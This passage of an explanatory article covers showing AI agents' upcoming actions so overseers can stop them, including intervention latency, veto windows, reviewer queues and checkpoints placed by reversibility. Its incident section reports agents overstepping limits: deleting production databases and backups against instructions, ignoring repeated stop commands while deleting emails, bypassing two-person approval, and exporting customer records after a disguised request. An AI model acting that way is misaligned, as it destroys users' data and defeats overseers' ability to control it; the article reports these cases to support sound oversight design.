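# Showing an AI Agent's Next Actions So That Overseers Can Intervene in Time

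## What it means to show an agent's next actions before they run

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and software or machinery carries them out. These actions change things such as an account balance, a file, or the position of a robot arm. Some agents can show what they are about to do, so that a person or a program can stop an action before it runs.

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a new hoverboard will not switch on. The shop's AI support agent finds the payment, concludes that the customer should have the money back and submits a refund to Stripe, which processes the shop's payments. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Stripe's guide to connecting agents to its payment system, Stripe can require a person's approval for some actions, including refunds. In that case, the agent passes on a link, and a supervisor at the shop opens it and reads the details.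 The agent can complete the refund only after the supervisor clicks Approve. If the agent has chosen the wrong amount or customer, the supervisor can leave the request unapproved, and it lapses after 24 hours without any money moving.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) defines agents as systems that "can autonomously perceive and take actions in an environment", which covers both the support agent and a robot. An action is one step the agent takes, such as a refund, a click or a movement of a few millimetres. The overseer is whoever sees an upcoming action and can stop or change it. Here that is the supervisor, but it may also be a program. For example, OpenAI's guide for developers, *Guardrails and human review*, allows "a person or policy" to approve or reject a sensitive action. A preview is whatever the overseer sees of the agent's actions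 before they run.

A language agent is built on a language model and acts mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside function, such as one that sends an email or creates a refund. A robot acts through a policy, a trained model that turns camera images and the robot's current position into movements.

A preview is possible in both cases because the model does not act alone. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, separate the model from the harness (the software that handles its requests and permissions) and from the environment where the consequences occur. The model proposes an action, the harness mediates, and the environment changes. A preview belongs at the middle step, when the harness has the proposed action but has not yet passed it on. The harness can then display the action, wait for an answer, or drop it.

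### Committed and tentative actions

An overseer needs to know whether the agent may still change the actions shown in a preview. A committed action will run as shown unless an overseer intervenes, while a tentative action may still be revised by the agent itself.

A committed action is one that the agent will not change further on its own, though someone else may still be able to stop it. The refund on the supervisor's screen is committed, but the supervisor can still refuse it. *Voice Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that people talk to, makes a similar distinction. The agent's reading of what the speaker wants is provisional until commitment, which can turn it into a request that is eligible for execution. That request still needs authorization to go through.

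A robot's display can show committed and tentative actions at once. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an operator wears a headset that draws the robot arm's predicted path into the room. The policy outputs 30 movements at a time and the arm carries out 20 a second, so the path reaches 1.5 seconds ahead. Only the first ten movements are committed. After half a second the policy delivers a new set of 30 and the robot discards the rest of the old one, so the last second of the path is tentative. For example, if a movement is due in 1.25 seconds, the policy will predict it twice more before then, and the version that runs will appear only about a quarter of a second ahead. The operator can take over at any moment by holding a trigger, even during the committed movements.

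Letting a committed action pass means accepting it, but an overseer who lets a tentative action pass has not necessarily accepted what the agent will do, because the agent may replace it with something worse. Objecting to a tentative action may also be unnecessary, since the agent might have dropped it anyway. A preview should therefore mark where the committed part ends. In the headset, the path darkens gradually towards the later movements, even though the boundary is sharp. The boundary can also move. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) reports that most policies of this type run a fixed number of movements before predicting again. Some newer methods, including the one that paper proposes, lengthen or shorten the committed part to suit the situation.

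### A robot's movements, a plan, a tool call

The robot's preview is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the policy outputs at once. The overseer sees it as a path in space or as an overlay on a camera image. Each preview stays up briefly, half a second in the system of Jiang and colleagues, before the next replaces it. The robot does not wait for approval, so the overseer watches it move and steps in if the path ahead looks wrong. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, notes that execution in physical environments has to continue while the agent computes its next action. If a robot arm stopped for permission twice a second, folding a towel, one of the tasks in the headset study, would take a very long time.

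A language agent can show a plan, usually a list of steps in ordinary words, before it does anything. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes a refund agent built with Portia, an open-source toolkit. A planning agent first writes out the steps: read the customer's request, compare it with the refund policy, find the customer's record, find the payment, create the refund, and write to the customer. Other agents then carry them out. The designer decides how long the plan stays on the screen, before and during the work, and whether the agent waits before acting. The Portia example stops at the start for the user to grant access to a Gmail account, and later for a person to approve the refund, but it doesn't ask anyone to approve the plan. *Plover* (2026), by contrast, describes an interface in which users inspect, revise and approve the plan before and during execution. A proposed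 revision stays separate from the current plan so that the user can judge it first.

Of the three forms, a plan covers the most steps ahead but specifies the least about each one. The refund agent writes its plan before it has looked up the customer, so the step can only read "create a refund against the payment". The agent finds out which payment that is several steps later.

A single tool call gives the details of an agent's next action. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which specifies a format for connecting language models to outside software, defines a call as a tool's name and its arguments, for example `get_weather` with the location New York. For a refund, the arguments would identify the payment and the amount. An overseer needs to see both the name and the arguments. Stripe warns that refunds go through a general tool called `stripe_api_write`, which also handles many other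 operations, so the name alone would not show that a call is a refund. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications show a tool's inputs to the user before the call is sent, and that a person always be able to deny it, but it prescribes no particular interface.

An agent can wait before making a tool call because the delay breaks nothing. In OpenAI's toolkit, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call, and the developer can store the paused run and resume it after the decision. This holding point is usually called an approval gate. In the Portia example, the refund proceeds if the person types "y", and any other answer ends the run without a refund. The preview may stay up for seconds or for days. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, which covers agents that hold their own access keys, describes refund requests that stay open for 14 days.

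### Logs and displayed reasoning

Much of what agent software displays looks like a preview but serves another purpose. A log, for example, records what the agent has already done. The line "refund of $80 to this customer" may read the same in a log and in a preview, but only in the log has the refund already run. For this reason, Bansal and colleagues treat what an agent is about to do, what it is doing now and what it has changed as separate communication problems. In one of their examples, an agent tidying a server deletes files that it classes as obsolete, including project documents the owner still needed. A complete log would help the owner find out what is missing but would not bring the documents back. *AgentClick* (2026), which describes a review tool for agents that work in a command-line terminal, likewise contrasts its approach, in which users step in before or during execution,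 with tools that analyse an agent's traces afterwards.

The same panel can both preview an agent's actions and record them. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and found a common design that shows thoughts, plans and actions as a step-by-step sequence, which users can follow live or retrace later. Such a panel is a preview only if it shows each action before the action runs. If it shows the action afterwards, it is a log, even if it updates quickly.

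The "thoughts" in these panels differ from a preview of the agent's actions. They are text in which a model works towards a decision, and they concern why the agent might do something rather than what it will do. They can help an overseer weigh a proposed action, and the Portia agent includes its assessment with the request for approval. But Feng and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on whether the text faithfully reflects the process inside the model, which an overseer cannot check by reading it.

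The timing of the reasoning text is also a problem. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that cut off models' reasoning at successive points and forced a choice of action at each. The text explicitly stated the chosen action in 753 decisions, and in 99.87% of these the forced choice had settled before the statement appeared, with a median lead of 523 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Before settling, the preferred action had switched six times on average. An overseer who reads along is therefore reading some text produced while the choice is still changing, and some produced after it has settled but before the text states it. This doesn't make the reasoning false, but it does make it a poor substitute for showing the action itself, which the harness can do exactly and at a known moment.

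### When the question comes too late

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with acceptable effort or expense. Refunds are nearly irreversible. After a shop sends one, it has "a very short window" to cancel it by hand, according to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*. Software is even more restricted. Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, the reference page for programmers, lets it cancel a refund only while the refund requires action from the customer, and most refunds never do. Once cancellation is no longer possible, the shop has to charge the customer again, which may mean sending a payment link and hoping the customer pays.

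If the supervisor's message arrives at that point, it is only a notification. It may have the same wording and the same two buttons as before, but clicking "no" changes nothing.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) describes a study in which 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech gave a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw five everyday tasks, one of which was to draft and send an email to a professor. The agent sent the email without showing it first. In their written comments, all 20 students objected that it had not asked, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to stop for a review.

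On a five-point scale, students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first. The average was 4.65 for the email and 2.40 for checking whether a graded assignment was ready to submit, although the researchers had designed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes. In that task the agent only named a file, and the student could look at it before doing anything. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks also differ in other ways, such as whether another person sees the result. The study measured what students wanted and had no comparison group that got a preview, so it supports asking before an irreversible step but doesn't show how many bad emails that would catch.

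An approval request can come too late even when the action has not run because, as Zhu and Cai note, it may arrive after the meaningful decision has been made. In the Portia example, the refund agent emails the customer only after the refund has gone through. If the agent sent the email first, the supervisor would be asked to approve a refund that the shop had already promised.

### Time, reach and match

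A preview helps when overseers have time to act on it, it reaches far enough ahead to include the harm, and it matches the actions the agent then runs.

Intervention latency is the time from when an action appears to when a stop takes effect. The operator in the headset has at most half a second to see a committed movement, judge it and squeeze a trigger, while the supervisor with the refund has a day. Some arrangements fall between these and let the agent proceed if nobody objects within a fixed veto window, so the length of the window matters a great deal.

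Reach, or lookahead, is how many steps or seconds the preview covers. Even an exact preview that leaves ample time to intervene can fail to reveal a harm if it shows too little at once. Zhu and Cai point out that a sequence of individually permitted calls may add up to an outcome that nobody would have permitted. For example, a supervisor who approves refunds one at a time could approve ten modest refunds to the same customer without seeing the total.

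Match is the easiest of the three to take for granted. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, observes that the action a model selects is not the same as the permission the system finally exercises. When an agent works by clicking on a screen, even a short delay is enough to make a check out of date, because windows can change between the check and the click. The refund has a similar problem. Stripe's two-party rule completes an approved action automatically, but in the confirmation flow that the supervisor used, the agent has to submit the refund again after the approval. The approval protects the shop only if the second request names the same payment and amount as the first.

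## Working out whether there is time to intervene

An intervention works only if it takes effect before the action does harm. The designer therefore has to estimate how long the whole intervention takes and how soon after the preview the harm would follow. The designer needs both estimates for the supervisor with the refund request and for the headset operator, though the timescales are very different.

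### The parts of intervention latency

Intervention latency includes more than a person's reaction time. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder of customer files while an operator monitors it alongside other work. This table uses invented times to show how the total builds up.

| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The preview reaches the operator's screen | 0.5 s |
| Notice | The operator looks at it | 3 s |
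| Understand | The operator reads what the agent will delete | 4 s |
| Decide | The operator concludes that the deletion is wrong | 2 s |
| Send | The operator finds and clicks the stop button | 1 s |
| Take effect | The stop reaches the software, which drops the call | 0.5 s |

The total is 11 seconds. The lead time starts at the same moment and ends at the last point where a stop would still prevent the harm. The operator can intervene only if:

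display + notice + understand + decide + send + take effect < lead time

If the deletion starts after ten seconds, the operator is one second late. An alert sound that cut the noticing time from three seconds to one would bring the total down to nine, so the stop would arrive in time. An instant connection would save only one second, which is not enough.

The lead time ends when the harm begins, which may be well before the agent finishes. If an agent deletes a thousand files one after another, the first is gone almost at once. Stopping the agent also takes time. A moving robot arm has to slow down, and a call that the harness has already sent to another company's server may still go through. A simple rule-checking program can detect and assess a problem and decide whether to intervene in a fraction of a second, but it can't make the arm brake faster.

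### Why the slowest responses matter most

The useful figure is the share of responses that take longer than the lead time, not the average latency, because each late response lets a harmful action through however fast the others are. Suppose the lead time is ten seconds. An operator stops nine harmful actions out of ten in four seconds each, but is on the phone for the tenth and takes 25. The average is 6.1 seconds, well below the lead time, yet one harmful action in ten goes through. Training that cuts the nine quick responses to two seconds would lower the average to 4.3 seconds without stopping any more harmful actions.

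Research on automated driving shows how widely people's response times can vary. Researchers time how long drivers take to resume control when an automated car signals that it has reached a situation it cannot handle. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes simulator tests by the engineers Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in which drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in situations that were not urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, the two engineers object that research on these handovers had come to rely on mean or median values alone. But their range does not show how many drivers were slow, so a designer cannot use it to work out what lead time would be enough for 99 drivers in 100.

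Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies to find out what makes drivers faster. Average times were shorter when:

- the situation was more urgent
- the driver was not holding a device or doing another visual task
- the request came as a sound or vibration, compared with a visual request or none
- the driver had already been through a takeover in the same experiment

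Age had no consistent effect. The average and the spread were closely linked, so a setting that slows the typical driver probably also produces more very slow ones.

These averages probably make drivers look faster than they are on the road. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers, point out in their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individuals could have taken much longer than the study averages, and that collisions are the outliers. Participants also knew they were in an experiment. The analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well they then drove.

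None of these times carries over directly to other agents. A driver has to steer, while a reviewer only has to click, but the reviewer may have far more to read first. A team that relies on people to intervene should time its own overseers, from when the preview appears to when the stop takes effect, and include some unannounced drills.

### What the agent does in the meantime

The same latency has different consequences depending on what the agent does while the overseer is deciding.

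If the agent waits for the overseer's answer before acting, a slow response delays the action but does no direct harm, provided that the gate holds the action back. The delay may still matter. For example, a price can change while the request is open, and a customer who wants a refund has to wait for it.

If the agent keeps going, latency is a hard limit, as it is for the headset operator. If a person can't respond within that limit, the designer can slow the agent down, show its actions earlier or give the job to a program. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), in *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation*, note that the speed of a response, as well as its accuracy, may be critical in deciding whether to automate it. They cite an analysis by Inagaki that compared human and automated control when time is short, such as after an engine failure during take-off.

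The veto window lies between these. The idea goes back at least to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. The report sets out ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer deciding everything. At level five, the computer carries out its chosen action only if the person approves. At level six, it informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action. At level seven, it acts first and reports afterwards. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scale in 2000, describing level six as giving the person a restricted time to veto. This is closer to how a timer works, but it drops the requirement that the time be sufficient, so a ten-second window that nobody could use would still fit.

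With a veto window, silence counts as consent. But an overseer may be silent because the action looks fine, because they didn't notice the request, or because the window closed before they finished reading it. The agent proceeds in all three cases, and a log that records only "no objection" doesn't show which one occurred.

Silence can also count as refusal when a timer runs out. The refund link in the earlier example, which lapses after a day, works this way. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies the same principle to cars that keep their lane without a driver's input. It has been in force since January 2021, and the treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties. When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car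 begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally stopping with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

The car must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond, but the regulation also allows for drivers who don't respond in that time. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation covers, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the normal upper limit for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. If the car holds its speed until it starts braking, the demand therefore has to come at least 19 seconds and 524 metres before the event. A driver who took 25.7 seconds to respond, like the slowest in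 the Southampton tests, could find the car already stationary.

The car cannot plan this way for an unexpected obstacle. It has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, and brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. The ten seconds are meant to give the driver a chance to respond, but the hazard may be less than ten seconds away.

The regulation also requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If the car cannot confirm this, it warns the driver, and it must issue a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds. When it issues a demand, it also shuts off films or other activities on its own screens. A veto window for a software agent could similarly open only once the software has confirmed that a reviewer is present.

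Stopping a car or an agent can cause harm. The regulation requires the car to choose the stopping place that minimises risk. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started, so its designer needs to decide in advance where it can safely stop.

### One reviewer for many agents

So far we have assumed that the overseer has only one action to judge. In practice, one person may review requests from many agents, so each request also has to wait its turn.

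Suppose a reviewer takes 33 seconds over each decision, and each run (one task from start to finish) has 17 checkpoints at which the agent asks for approval. One run then takes 17 × 33 = 561 seconds of reviewing, a little over nine minutes, so a person who did nothing else could cover 6.4 runs an hour. The section on how well people and automated reviewers judge proposed actions gives the source for the 33 seconds, and the section on testing an oversight arrangement gives the source for the 17 checkpoints.

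That is a ceiling, and a comfortable workload lies well below it. Requests do not arrive neatly spaced, so some have to wait while the reviewer deals with others. If they arrive at random and every decision takes the same time S, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request:

W = S × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the requests take up. As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit.

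| Runs per hour | Share of reviewer's time | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 14 seconds |
| 5 | 78% | 58 seconds |
| 6 | 94% | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 156% | Keeps growing |

Going from five runs an hour to six increases the load by a fifth but quadruples the wait. The waits are even longer if some decisions take much longer than others, which is likely. At six runs an hour, a request spends four minutes in the queue before anyone looks at it, so a designer who counted only the 33 seconds would badly underestimate the latency.

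At ten runs an hour, the reviewer receives about 94 minutes of work every hour. Over an eight-hour day, the review backlog grows to about four and a half hours. If the agents wait for approval, the reviewer can get through at most 51 of the day's 80 runs. If the agents continue without waiting, by the end of the day the reviewer is reading about actions that ran hours ago.

A veto window hides the overload because the agents keep acting even when the reviewer falls behind. Suppose the window is five minutes and the reviewer takes requests in order of arrival. About nine minutes after the overload begins, the wait passes five minutes. From then on, every request expires before the reviewer opens it, so the reviewer keeps working but can't stop anything. The software could remove expired requests from the queue, but the reviewer would still get through at most 109 of the 170 requests that arrive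 each hour. The other 61, more than a third, would go ahead without review.

A second reviewer would bring the load at ten runs an hour back to 78%. Deciding twice as fast would in theory do the same, but would probably make the reviewer's judgement worse. The remaining option is to have fewer checkpoints. Zhu and Cai caution against justifying this by the growing length of the tasks that AI models can complete. A common measure of this ability, the 50% time horizon, does not show how long an agent can safely run unattended. It describes tasks by how long they take a human, and a model still fails half of the tasks at its horizon.

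### Incidents in which nobody could stop the agent

Public records contain many cases in which an intervention came too late or did not work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies 695 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, two public collections that held 3,754 entries in June 2026. The researchers searched the collections for the names of known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the linked reports and excluded 255 cases, for example because no real agent was involved or no harm had occurred. The set is incomplete, because they checked 280 entries that the search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study.

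The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. In 54 of these, the agent was working largely on its own. The incidents come from reports by journalists and others, which favour severe and public failures, so the counts do not measure how common such failures are. They also do not measure how much a preview helps, because the study puts an agent whose user approves a plan in advance in the same category as one whose user sees only a summary afterwards.

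In one of the 60 incidents, a Cursor coding agent was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS. It found an access key that the company had obtained to manage domain names but that also allowed deletions, and used it to delete the company's live database and all the backups stored with it. This took about nine seconds. The operator in the invented example needed 11 seconds, so even with a preview on the screen from the start, they would have been too late unless the agent waited for an answer.

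An agent at a financial services firm exported 45,000 customer records after someone sent it a request worded as routine administration. The agent did not pause for approval, and the firm's system logged the export only after the data had left. A checkpoint before the export would have given a reviewer time to intervene, although the same wording might have deceived the reviewer too.

Sometimes overseers have time to intervene but can't see what the agent is about to do. In one case, an attacker got into a trading agent's control panel and queued deceptive instructions to move funds. Nobody saw the instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency was gone. Wang and colleagues classify this as a case of limited visibility. A display of pending actions might have been enough to prevent the loss if someone had been watching it.

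Warnings do not ensure that someone is watching. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months died when his car drove under a lorry. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

In 42 incidents someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, but did not regain control. A director of alignment at Meta watched OpenClaw, the agent that the Virginia Tech students used, begin deleting her Gmail inbox in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on and had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process there. She had noticed the problem, understood it, decided to act and sent the command, and the only step that failed was the last one, where the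 command should have stopped the agent. The case supports Zhu and Cai's warning that an available takeover button does not prove effective control.

Whether a stop works depends largely on where it is sent. A stop sent to the model as another message works only if the model reads it and complies. The same is true of a prohibition given in advance, which Wang and colleagues describe as a request that the agent weighs against others. A coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's production database after he had told it to make no changes. A stop sent to the harness does not depend on the model's compliance, because the harness can refuse to pass on any further calls.

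A control outside the model can still fail if the agent's permissions allow the agent to bypass it. Amazon normally requires two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025 its Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed that requirement. It deleted the environment it was working on to recreate it, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

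## Choosing how far ahead to show and where to pause

A longer preview gives the overseer more time to intervene and shows more of where the steps lead. But it is less likely to match what the agent does, and it takes longer to read.

If the agent keeps going while the overseer decides, the lookahead has to cover at least the intervention latency. The operator in the earlier example needed 11 seconds to stop a deletion. If that agent acted every two seconds, the operator would have to see each action at least six steps before it ran. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of running as shown if the steps before it did. The chance that all six run as shown is 0.95⁶, or 74%. For 30 steps, it is 21%. Real agents may do better or worse, and the section on approving plans covers how plan adherence falls as plans get longer.

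A short preview is more accurate but may hide a problem that builds up over several steps, as with the ten refunds to one customer. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent investigating a system outage that reads logs containing a secret access key, summarises the failures and prepares a message to the on-call team's Slack channel. The summary could carry the key into the message.

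If the agent waits for an answer, the overseer has time to respond without a long preview and needs to see later actions only for context. The preview can then show the next action exactly and outline the later ones. For the refund, it would show the exact payment amount, followed by "write to the customer". But every pause takes up the overseer's time, so the designer has to decide how many pauses to include and where.

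### A model of when to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, offer a way to calculate this. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something was wrong, most of them went through the same sequence:

- **Confirm:** the user compares the result with what they wanted.
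- **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, the user goes through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
- **Correct:** the user tells the agent how to fix that step.
- **Redo:** the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

In this model, the user checks steps that have already run rather than previewing the next ones, and the pause stops the agent from building on a mistake.

The model treats a task as N steps. Each step has some chance of being right if all the earlier ones were, and after the first mistake every later state counts as wrong. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

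T(i, j) = confirm + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo + V(m − 1)]

- "Confirm" is the time for one check, and "correct" is the time to explain a fix. "Diagnose" and "redo" are times per step. All four can vary from step to step, but the formula is simpler if they don't.
- P is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right.
- F(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one. The sum Σ covers every m from i + 1 to j.
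- V(x) is the lowest expected time for finishing the task when the user has verified everything up to step x.

Every check takes the user's time. If the steps checked are all correct, the only other time to count is from step j onwards. If step m was the first mistake, the user inspects the m − i steps up to and including it and explains the fix, and the agent repeats steps m to j. The repeated steps may go wrong again, so the calculation resumes from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps because it takes the same time under any schedule.

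The program finds the best checkpoints by working backwards from the end of the task. There is always a check after the last step, and nothing remains after it, so V(N) is zero. With one step left, the only option is to check after that step. With two left, the program compares checking after the next step with checking after both, using the value it has just calculated. It continues back to the start of the task, recording the best next checkpoint for each position. V(i) also appears on the right-hand side of the equation, for the case where the first remaining step fails, so the program must rearrange the equation to solve for V(i). If the agent changes its plan, the program repeats the calculation for the remaining steps.

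### The same task at two error rates

In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues use a 16-step image-editing task in which a check takes 10 seconds, diagnosis 3 seconds per step, and redoing 10 seconds per step. The table applies the formula to this task for one agent that gets 91% of steps right and another that gets 99% right. It leaves out the time for explaining fixes, as the researchers do when they compute schedules, because every mistake needs a fix no matter when the user finds it.

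| When the user checks | Expected time at 91% | Expected time at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 196 s | 164 s |
| After every fourth step | 105 s | 47 s |
| Only at the end | 187 s | 29 s |

When the agent has a 91% chance of getting each step right, the best schedule has checks after steps 4, 8, 12 and 16. The agent completes all 16 steps without a mistake in only 22% of runs. If step 2 goes wrong, 30 seconds of work must be redone if the mistake is caught after step 4, compared with 150 seconds if it is caught at the end.

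When the agent gets 99% of its actions right, the best schedule is a single check at the end. About 85% of runs contain no mistake, so three extra checks would add 30 seconds to every run but limit the damage in only about one in seven.

Pauses should also be further apart if checks take longer, or if diagnosing errors and redoing the work are quick. Where some steps are less reliable than others, the checks cluster around the less reliable ones. If all steps are about equally reliable, the exact positions matter little. In simulations with 5,000 runs per schedule, the best of the schedules that placed checks at random took only slightly longer than the calculated schedule. A designer who gets the number of checks roughly right therefore gains most of the benefit.

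### How the model did with real users

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent in two ways, checking at the model's checkpoints and checking only at the end. They did this for three tasks: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and cooking in the video game *Overcooked*.

The model's checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The time fell by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because users had fewer steps to consider.

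The time saving applies to runs that contain a mistake. Each participant also had one run without a mistake, but the paired comparison doesn't include it. At the accuracies the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would have no mistake, and extra checks would only add time to those runs.

The researchers also assumed that between 87.5% and 93% of steps would be right, based on trial runs with agents available in 2025. Agents have improved since. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, doubled its success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A team that uses the model should therefore estimate accuracy from its own agent's recent runs and keep updating the estimate.

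The larger limitation is that the model minimises time without accounting for harm. The formula assigns ten seconds to redoing a step, whether the step crops a photo or pays a supplier. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and leave mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

### Placing pauses by consequence

The formula's redo term doesn't apply to irreversible actions, because repeating the step doesn't undo the first attempt. Suppose an agent sends payments of $10,000, gets 1% of them wrong, and loses the money each time. The average loss is $100 per payment. A ten-second check by someone who earns $36 an hour costs ten cents, and it saves an average of $50 per payment even if the reviewer catches only half of the mistakes. Yet at 99% accuracy the time model would put the only check at the end of the task, after the money was gone.

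Before using the time model, the designer should therefore sort actions by whether they can be reversed. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of tool calls, each with a default policy. The table condenses these into three groups. Most of the examples come from *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades 12 kinds of agent action at a financial firm.

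| Group | Examples | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Drafting a memo, adding an internal case note, editing a file after saving a copy | Act, and report afterwards |
| Costly to reverse | Blocking a customer's card, closing a case, changing access rights | Ask first, or stay within a budget that someone has approved |
| Irreversible | Releasing a wire transfer, filing a report with a regulator, deleting the only copy of a file | Stop for approval every time |

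The time model can schedule checks within the first group. Actions in the last group need a pause before they run, however reliable the agent is.

An action with an "undo" button may still be irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for a true restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent (or whoever it acts for) can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, a deleted public post fails the third condition if anyone has read it.

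Sorting actions by reversibility involves judgement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes notifying a customer as hard to reverse, whereas Waghmare and Sufi treat any message intended for outsiders as irreversible. They drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI help, and one of them then reviewed a sample, again with AI help. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. A tool's name may not be enough to tell whether its action can be reversed. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

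Official guidance broadly supports this approach. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action in long tasks and should set intervention points according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

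Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets agents read data without approval and requires stricter approval for payments, deletions and external messages than for low-risk changes. It also advises using fixed rules to sort requests by risk. If a language model sorts them and reads the same untrusted content as the agent, an attacker could trick it into labelling a dangerous request as low-risk.

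It may be practical for an agent to stop before every irreversible action, because these actions seem to be rare. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so an agent that handles payments or customer emails would probably stop much more often.

Sorting actions doesn't always reduce the number of approval requests, however. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that it would have produced 1,904 requests. Simply requiring approval for every action except reads would have produced 1,895. Their policy also required approval for actions that were difficult but possible to reverse, and for some web visits that could leak data. A team worried about approval fatigue, which a later section covers, should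 count the requests its own rules would produce before adopting them.

### When undo can replace a preview

If an overseer can reliably reverse an action, they don't need to see it in advance. The agent can work without interruption, and the overseer can review the result. This also avoids the trade-off between how far ahead a preview reaches and how accurate it is, because the overseer sees what the steps did rather than a prediction.

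Coding agents show why this is useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. In one case, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's entire home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

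Of the reported harms and attacks where it was clear whether recovery was possible, 40% caused permanent loss, 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. The reports come mostly from complaints on software sites and social media, so they don't show how often agents damage files.

Approval prompts often failed to help because they showed a command but not its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. In 31 reports the prompt gave the user too little information, and in 80 the user had set the agent to run without asking. Rules that block specific commands were also unreliable, since an agent barred from the usual delete command can delete a file with a short Python program.

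Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that moves the control from commands to files. It combines three mechanisms:

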